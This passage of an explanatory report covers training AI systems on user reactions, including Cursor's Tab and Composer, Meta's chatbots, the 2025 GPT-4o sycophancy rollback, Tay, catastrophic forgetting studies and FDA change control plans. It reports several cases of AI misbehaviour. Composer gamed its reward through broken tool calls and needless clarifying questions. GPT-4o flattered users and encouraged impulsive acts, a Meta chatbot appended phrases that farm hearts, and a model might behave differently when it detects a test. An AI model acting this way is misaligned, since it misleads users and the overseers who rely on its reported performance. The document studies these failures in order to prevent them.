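The numbers reflect Cursor's judgement that one useful suggestion makes up for three useless ones. If rejections carried no penalty, the model would do best by suggesting something after every keystroke. It would suggest almost nothing except obvious closing brackets if Cursor rewarded only a high acceptance rate. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

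In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a small separate model to decide which suggestions to show, according to an outside analysis that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite. The model scored each suggestion from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15%. With a separate filter, engineers can change the threshold without retraining the main model. Cursor instead trained its main model, Tab, to decide whether to show a suggestion, so that the decision could draw on everything Tab had learned about code.

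Cursor's two results for Tab together imply that users accepted about 1% more suggestions, whatever the original acceptance rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300 (an invented rate), the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The improvement is therefore almost entirely a reduction in interruptions, which is valuable, but programmers did not get noticeably more usable code.

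An acceptance is also only a proxy for a good suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source reproduction of Cursor's method in which the software records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer stops to answer the phone before reading a suggestion, the software counts it as rejected. Such errors matter less when they are random, because millions of other reactions outweigh them.

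### Why the reactions must be to the current version

Cursor updates Tab with a policy gradient method. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in this case the model itself. If s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action and R is the reward, the direction in which to change the parameters θ is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

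The gradient of the logarithm is the change that would make an action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward makes actions that users accepted more likely and those they rejected less likely. E is the average over the current model's actions, weighted by how often it takes each one. Once an update changes those frequencies, reactions to the previous version no longer give the right average.

Suppose that in some situation the old version makes suggestion A 90% of the time and suggestion B 10% of the time, and an update reverses these shares. Of 1,000 stored reactions, 900 are to A, but engineers need mostly reactions to B for the next update. They can correct the balance by giving each reaction to B a weight of 9 and each reaction to A a weight of 1/9, but the result then depends mainly on 100 users. Weighting can't help with a suggestion the old version never made, because there are no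 reactions to it.

A similar problem arises if Tab stops making suggestions in some situation. Cursor then no longer learns whether users would have accepted them, just as a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid a loan. Policy gradient methods therefore need some randomness in the model's choices.

Old data can also cause errors in a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people will judge an answer. Cursor scores Tab directly from users' reactions, but many developers train on a reward model's predictions instead. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the answer that human annotators preferred in 72.5% of comparisons from the September batch, but in only 57.2% of those from October.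 On annotators' live conversations with the chat model, the reward model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that models exploit a reward model's errors more as they move further from its training data.

### Two ways Composer raised its reward without doing better work

Developers train most coding agents in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so a model trained only in simulation learns to work with an unrealistic user. Training on real use removes that error, but it also exposes the model to every flaw in how Cursor collects users' reactions and converts them into rewards. Composer exploited at least two of these flaws during training. This is called reward hacking, in which a model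 earns more reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the tool call was invalid. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a completed task scores 1 and a failed one scores −1. On a task that Composer can complete 20% of the time, an attempt with valid calls scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call in effect scores 0 because the example is discarded. Training therefore favoured broken calls on tasks at which Composer was likely to fail. Cursor had unintentionally given Composer a zero-reward option like the one Tab has when it makes no suggestion. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. It doesn't explain in its account how the problem was found.

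In the second hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing. Cursor says that the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. It caught the behaviour through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize it.

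This second case casts some doubt on one of Cursor's published results. A model that avoids risky edits will make fewer edits overall, but a larger proportion of them are likely to stay in the code. That proportion could therefore rise while users get less done. Cursor doesn't say whether the 2.28% increase came before or after the correction. The increase would be easier to interpret if Cursor also reported the number of edits per request.

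Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their code to work and react badly if it doesn't, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. The argument is good when users notice the fault and the reward reflects their annoyance. But a needless question can look like carefulness, and such questions increased even though Cursor was training on users' responses, so monitoring outside the reward was still necessary.

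### Why a training metric cannot be the independent monitor

A metric such as the share of answers that users like may be a reasonable guide to quality before a model is trained on it. Training then reinforces whatever raises the metric, whether that is better answers or something else that users happen to like, so a further rise does not show whether the answers have improved.

Suppose a chatbot gives both frank and flattering answers. In this invented example, users like 60% of the frank answers and 70% of the flattering ones, but 80% of the frank answers help them, compared with only 50% of the flattering ones. Training the chatbot on these likes raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 90%.

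| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 10% | 90% |
| Answers that users like | 61% | 69% |
| Answers that help | 77% | 53% |

A team monitoring only likes would see an 8-point improvement while the real quality of the service fell by 24 points. More data would not help, because the likes accurately measure something other than quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the same can happen with a reward model that fits people's stated preferences well, because optimizing against it leads the model being trained to answers unlike those in the original data.

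Meta had a metric that worked well until the company trained on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will give an answer a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to attract these reactions, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in reactions. The researchers then trained the chatbot with the predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

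With the largest weight on this reward, Love reactions rose by 28% in a live trial, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The model also learned to end messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use the heart to end a conversation warmly, so these phrases prompted hearts and made the reactions worse evidence that the answers were good. A smaller weight raised Love reactions by 9.7% with little loss of helpfulness, and Han and colleagues considered it the better balance.

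Nie and colleagues found in their work on AI characters that an unusually high training score was a warning. The reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal traffic, the figure was only 43.7%. In a seven-day live trial, use per active user fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who were active barely changed. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the win rates on user and internal traffic, as a sign that training has gone too far.

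Meta's live trial revealed the error because it was independent of the reward model. But it measured how much people used the characters, which can't show whether the conversations were good for users. To judge that, a team needs a measurement that is closer to users' interests and isn't part of the reward, such as expert review of a random sample of conversations. If the team uses this measurement to choose among dozens of versions, it will still tend to select those that do well by luck or through a new shortcut. It is safer to change the reviewed cases regularly and keep some of them out of release decisions.

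### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Like Cursor's updates, this one used reactions from users, but it was one of five major updates in about a year, whereas Cursor retrained its model every few hours.

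OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new reward, combined with changes to memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

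The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but its offline evaluations did not test for it. The small group of users who tried the new version in a live trial seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of reaction that had helped to train the model, so a good result was likely even if the answers had not improved. A more gradual release would probably not have stopped the update, because those measurements would have stayed acceptable at every stage.

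The best warning came from people's impressions of the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and that staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable figures than to these impressions.

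OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, then on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but it had already exposed its whole user base, about 500 million people a week, to a fault that its own testers had partly noticed.

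The rollback did not remove the problem entirely, because the late March version that OpenAI returned to was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Chief executive Sam Altman had described the last couple of updates that way. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Their investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The April update was in service for only a few days, so it can't account for all of these cases, and a newspaper investigation can't establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

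User ratings are probably not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of models. It generally increased most during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. The study did not examine OpenAI's update, so the thumbs-up data may still have contributed there. But the results suggest that removing the new reward would leave some sycophancy, which is consistent with what happened after the rollback.

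### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when trial results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its live trials, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. The commitment to block launches most directly addresses OpenAI's earlier decision to overrule its testers' warning.

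In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This will help only if the company measures satisfaction well. Four employees told the New York Times that users of HH were more likely to come back daily, so a reward based on return visits could have made the flattery worse. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. Engineers could then see which behaviour a hack was exploiting and penalize it, but they would still have to decide which behaviours are good for users.

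OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward to train the model against it, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live trials, sycophancy became 69% less prevalent among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users.

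The live result is the stronger evidence because it comes from a random sample of real answers. But the system card doesn't say whether OpenAI used the same scoring method in training and in measuring the improvement. If it did, some of the measured reduction could come from flattery the method doesn't detect, and human reviewers who had no part in the training would be a better check. OpenAI had created the sycophancy test it lacked in April, but it then trained the model to reduce sycophancy, so it needs another test.

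### Tay and deliberate manipulation

ChatGPT's users gave sincere ratings, but some people try to corrupt a system on purpose. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay was supposed to get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its replies to individuals. Within hours, Tay was repeating, and then generating, racist and political provocations, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft suspended the account after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

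Microsoft had filtered content, run user studies and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company apologized and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. It did not disclose what the vulnerability was, or whether the attackers had changed Tay's parameters, added text to a memory from which it drew replies, or simply used a function that made it repeat what they wrote. The incident shows that hostile users can quickly take advantage of an adaptive product. Without those details, it does not show that they retrained Tay's model, although people often cite it as proof that learning from the public is dangerous.

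The repair depended on how attackers had manipulated Tay. If they only made it repeat their words, blocking the repeat function would have been enough. If they changed its parameters, Microsoft would have had to restore an earlier version and remove their messages from the training data.

A large service is harder to corrupt as a whole. If attackers sent Tab 10,000 false reactions a day, those would make up 1 in 40,000 of its requests. But if they targeted a programming library that appears in only 20,000 genuine requests a day, a third of the reactions about that library would be false. Limiting how much any one account can contribute would help, as would comparing acceptance rates between new and established users.

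### Where users are good judges

Learning from use has advantages despite these failures. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators following written guidelines may not share the priorities of ordinary users. Users' requests also reflect changes in the operating environment, such as a new version of a programming library, while a fixed training set becomes outdated. In Meta's work on AI characters, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased use in live trials. However, because users' reactions were noisy even after extensive filtering, Meta relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences and used the reactions mostly to help select training data.

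How well the method works depends largely on whether users can judge an answer when they react to it. A programmer usually knows what the next line should do and can see whether Tab's suggestion matches. Someone asking whether to leave a job may not know for years whether the advice was good, but can tell immediately whether it was pleasant. The case for training on reactions is therefore much stronger for code completion than for personal advice. It is also fairly strong for GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers each request. OpenAI continuously trains the router on measured correctness as well as on signals from users, such as when they switch models.

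Longer tasks could improve the feedback. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of an edit, and Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for longer before anyone checks on them. Users would then react less often, but each reaction would be to a finished result they could test. The feedback would also arrive later, so updates would either be slower or rely on data from older versions of the model.

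Even programmers may accept a suggestion that works but contains a security flaw, without noticing the flaw, and the training would reward it in the same way as safe code. Running a security scanner on a random sample of accepted suggestions could reveal whether such flaws were becoming more common, as long as the developer kept the results out of the reward.

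## Experiments on what a model loses when it learns something new

Even when users are good judges, a model retrained on their reactions can lose skills that those users didn't need. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Any update can cause forgetting, whether it is part of a rapid cycle like Cursor's or a single round of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples).

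### How new training damages old skills

A neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, and training changes whichever ones reduce the error on the current data. If that data includes nothing from an earlier task, training does nothing to preserve the model's behaviour on that task.

Even a model with two parameters can get an old task wrong after learning a new one. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both parameters are 1. The old task has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 2, which the model gives. The new task has the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 3, but the model gives 1. Because x₂ is 0 in the new task, w₂ has no effect on the error, so training changes only w₁, from 1 to 3. The model then gets the new task right, but its answer to the old task changes from 2 to 4.

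The model could do both tasks correctly with w₁ at 3 and w₂ at −1, but training on the new example alone does not change w₂.

### A score for forgetting

To measure forgetting, a team tests every earlier task again after each update. If a(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after update i, a common forgetting score after update k is

$$F_k=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{i<k}a(i,j)-a(k,j)\Big)$$

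This is the best earlier accuracy on each old task minus its accuracy now, averaged over the old tasks. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| After training on | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 80% | | |
| Task B | 84% | 90% | |
| Task C | 70% | 84% | 88% |

Task A has lost 14 points from its best score and task B has lost 6, so the forgetting score is the average, 10 points. Task A's loss would be only 10 points if measured from its first score, which leaves out the 4 points it gained when the model learned task B.

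Comparing a new version with the best earlier score tends to overstate forgetting when there are many versions, because the best score is partly luck. If 30 versions are equally good and each measurement has an independent standard error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average, so the next version will seem to have forgotten something even if it hasn't. Retesting the best earlier version on fresh questions removes this bias.

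### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

Developers mostly fine-tune language models by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much each method makes a model forget.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning rewarded only success. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and programming, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. Because poor settings can make a method look bad, they trained dozens of models with each method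 and compared the best tradeoffs between learning and forgetting.

Reinforcement learning on a new task left the model's old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry showed the same tradeoff at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not prevent the forgetting.

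In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) give figures for a similar comparison. They define the loss as the original model's accuracy minus the trained model's, averaged over tasks other than the new one. Figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
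|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

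Supervised fine-tuning to follow instructions lowered Llama's performance on other tasks five times as much as Qwen's, so a team can't assume that a recipe that is safe for one model is safe for another. Training in smaller steps reduced the forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task.

Both research teams traced the difference to where the answers used in training come from. Reinforcement learning uses the current model's answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually uses answers from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning still caused severe forgetting when it used answers the model had generated before training. When they had the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it caused little or no forgetting.

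These results are mildly reassuring about Cursor's method, which also trains on reactions to the current version. But the experiments rewarded correct answers rather than answers users liked, and a model can learn to flatter users without losing any of its old skills.

### How far the model has moved

According to *RL's Razor*, the amount of forgetting depends on how far the updated model's outputs have moved from the original's on the new task. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the updated model's probability, then

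$$D(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts from the new task. It is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and it becomes large if the updated model has almost stopped giving answers that the original gave often. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and two different updates each raise accuracy from 90% to 99%.

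| | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answers | Divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| Update 1 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.14 nats |
| Update 2 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 nats |

Both updates score the same on an accuracy test, but the second moves the model eleven times as far from the original. Supervised fine-tuning would produce something like the second update if all the example answers were A. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first because it rewards A and B equally, which creates no pressure to change their ratio. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the fully successful model closest to the original.

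To test the idea thoroughly, the researchers used a network small enough to train thousands of times. They trained it to recognise clothing and to label digits, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved accounted for 34% to 58%.

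The researchers also calculated which correct labels would move the network least and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that how far it moves matters more than the training method. In the language models, however, the curve accounted for only 71% of the variation, and Chen and colleagues report that the relationship does not always hold in their experiments.

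### Using the distance as a release check

A developer could measure this distance before releasing an update. The developer would collect prompts from the new task, sample answers from the original model, and compute the log probability of each answer under both models. The average difference in log probability estimates the divergence. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 nats, 400 answers give a standard error of 0.1 nats. This method doesn't require grading the answers or having data from old tasks.

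The team would have to set the limit using earlier updates to the same model, after measuring how much each update made the model forget. A limit from another model or task may not transfer, partly because long answers can differ at more points than short ones.

The check is better suited to deciding how much testing an update needs than to approving it. A large distance may reflect a change the developer wanted, such as a completely different style of answer. A small distance is evidence only that typical effects are small, because an average over new-task prompts can miss a serious change in how the model handles other inputs.

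### Models that update themselves

A model that learns from every document it reads could go through many updates without an engineer reviewing each one. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, called SEAL, in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. The model reads a passage, writes out what follows from it and trains on that text. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the texts that lead to the best answers, so the model learns to write better training material.

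This worked well for single updates. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on both the passage and its own notes raised accuracy to 39.7%. After the model learned to write better notes, accuracy rose to 47.0%, slightly higher than with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

Zweiger and colleagues then gave the model a sequence of eight passages, updating it after each one and retesting it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. The decline is unsurprising because the reward depended only on the current passage and gave no credit for notes that preserved earlier knowledge. The researchers suggest changing the reward to penalize losses on earlier tasks.

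*STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that tests each proposed update and rejects it or scales it down if it would cause too much forgetting. The gate works like a release check for each update, but it can't catch forgetting that its tests don't measure.

### Four ways to limit forgetting

The two-parameter model shows how the main countermeasures differ.

| Training method | w₁ | w₂ | Old answer (should be 2) | New answer (should be 3) |
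|---|---|---|---|---|
| New example only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Replaying the old example | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Penalizing movement | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Frozen model, with an add-on for the new task | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, so that the training loss also includes errors on the old task. It is the most direct remedy, but it adds training time and requires the old data, which a company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't have.

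The second method needs less old data because it penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known version, adds a term to the training loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, Fᵢ is its estimated importance to the old tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the table, λ and both importances are 1, and the resulting compromise gets both answers wrong by 1. The penalty treats each parameter separately, so it penalizes lowering w₂ even though that would make up for raising w₁. The experiments in *RL's Razor* suggest a similar weakness. Movement weighted by importance accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting, so the size of the movement doesn't reliably predict how much the model forgets.

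A third approach freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on module. LoRA, a common type, adds two narrow matrices alongside a large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA module of rank 32 has about 262,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The add-on in the table adds 2 to the output. If it stays switched on for the old task, the old answer becomes 4, the same error as with no protection. SEAL used LoRA, and its model still forgot what it had learned earlier. To protect old behaviour, the system has to switch the module on only for the right requests, and the component that makes this choice can fail.

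Finally, a system can store new facts outside the model and retrieve them when needed. *DYNA* (2026) stores them in a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relations between them, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model therefore can't forget, but the system can still get worse if a new entry contradicts an old one or retrieval finds the wrong entry. Retrieval also adds work to every request.

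### Two results from 2026

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but for many tasks a company has only examples of good answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to use such examples to train a model on its own answers. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives the question and an example answer. Another copy, the student, receives only the question and writes an answer. Training shifts the student's probabilities, token by token, towards the teacher's.

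The method depends on the teacher making good use of the example without changing much else. On tool use, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the tasks without examples and all of them with examples. The teacher's outputs were 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. These distances were measured in the opposite direction from those in *RL's Razor*.

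The researchers then taught one model chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence. It learned each skill while keeping the earlier ones when trained with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next.

They also taught the model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. To test whether it could use the facts, they asked indirect questions, such as which countries had needed international aid.

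| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article supplied with each question | 91% | 100% |

The last row shows the best case for memory outside the model, because a real retrieval system would sometimes supply the wrong article. Even so, external memory is a strong alternative to self-distillation, which takes about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. External memory will usually be the better choice for facts that change often, while self-distillation makes more sense for skills, which are harder to look up.

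The method did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, because the small model learned too little from the examples in its prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues acknowledge that models trained this way still lose some old abilities. The three skills tested are also far fewer than a product would accumulate over years of updates.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that forgetting was concentrated in the output parameters of tokens that were rare in the new training text. A language model has a set of these parameters for each token in its vocabulary. Each training step raises the probability of the token that came next and lowers the probabilities of all the others. So if a model trains on Korean text, for example, the probabilities of tokens that appear mainly in other languages are lowered repeatedly, with hardly any examples to raise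 them again.

A one-line change to the optimizer, the part of the training code that updates the parameters, reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% in seven of eight settings; the eighth was unstable. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and the change did not impair their learning of the new material. Combined with replay, it reduced forgetting by 80% in one test with Korean text. Correcting the same parameters after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, so a developer who discovers the problem late would do better to go back to the earlier version and train again.

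### When harmless data changes unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate even when every training example is correct. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical questions with correct answers but no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 23.5%. The model had learned to imitate the brevity of the examples as well as their content. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7%.

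A model can also lose safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, because it learned that in earlier training too. Chen and colleagues included two sets of safety questions among their old tasks because fine-tuning often erodes safety. They cite Qi et al., who write in their title that this happens "even when users do not intend to". Chen and colleagues' table averages safety losses with losses in other abilities, so it doesn't show how much safety the model lost with each method.

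Sometimes a model acquires a new fault instead of losing an old skill. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated questions. As a hypothetical example, a model trained on bad car-repair advice might start to give callous answers about relationships. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is broad but uneven, so a few spot checks could easily miss it. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in partly similar directions on the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. The model's activity before fine-tuning also helped predict which questions it would later answer badly. If this holds more widely, developers could use that earlier activity to choose what to test.

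### What regression tests should include

A regression test therefore has to cover much more than the task being updated. It should include other skills, refusals of dangerous requests, willingness to answer harmless ones, and features of the responses such as length and language. A sample of ordinary user requests would add uses nobody thought to list. The results need to stay separate, because an average can hide a large loss in one ability.

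Testing many abilities takes a lot of graded answers. Suppose a team monitors 50 abilities, each with a normal pass rate of 80%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 70% in any one of them. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each ability, it needs about 230 graded answers per ability from each version of the model. But if the tests are independent, a harmless update will then set off at least one false alarm 92% of the time. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate to 5% takes about 570 answers per ability, or 28,500 for each version. Software can grade many of these answers, but not those about relationships.

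Developers should also investigate an apparent loss before rejecting the update. The model may still have the skill but give its answers in a format that the grading software doesn't recognise. Studies cited by Chen and colleagues suggest that a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt can sometimes restore abilities that seemed lost.

### What they cannot cover

Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model was able to do before an update, so any test will miss some losses. Rare conditions are especially hard to cover. If the phrase that triggers a fault occurs in one request in a million, a test of 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of including it. Short tests also miss faults that develop over long sessions, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently in use. A staged release and continued monitoring can catch some of these problems, but only after they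 have reached users.

Regression tests can also count a correct change as a loss. If a government changes a tax rate but the test's answer key still lists the old one, an updated model that gives the new rate will be marked wrong. Someone has to keep the answer key current, and decide which losses are acceptable before seeing how well the new version does on its main task.

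## United States rules for medical devices that change after approval

Before a medical device goes on sale in the United States, its manufacturer can state in writing which losses in performance it will accept from later updates, and have a regulator review that decision.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer generally has to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can be such a change. Suppose a manufacturer retrains its model every month and each FDA review takes three months (an invented figure). By the time the FDA clears January's version, the manufacturer has trained three newer ones. The manufacturer could leave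 the model unchanged instead, but the model may then become less accurate as patients and equipment change.

A manufacturer can change a device after approval without a new submission if it follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA reviewed together with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts for an AI device's plan, and the FDA's August 2025 reissue recommends the same three.

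The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, describes plans as fully optional. But a manufacturer that has a plan must follow it. A device changed in breach of its plan is generally adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

### What a plan contains

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These may include retraining on more data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving results for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The description also states how often updates will happen and whether every device will get the same update. If each hospital gets its own version,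 the manufacturer has many models to test and less data for each.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change.

| Part of the protocol | What the manufacturer sets out |
|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect data that represent the device's patients, establish the correct answers, and keep test data away from model development |
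| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift |
| Performance evaluation | Which metrics and statistical tests it will use, and what results a new version has to achieve |
| Update procedures | How the new version will reach users, what the manufacturer will tell them, and how it will monitor the device afterwards |

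The acceptance criteria, the results a new version has to achieve, limit the manufacturer most. If a version fails to meet them, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the version. It may test again if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable if, say, someone loaded the wrong test file, but it also tempts manufacturers to look for a reason to retest. If an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing one test, a second attempt on fresh data raises its overall chance to nearly 10%.

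On rollback, the guidance only asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

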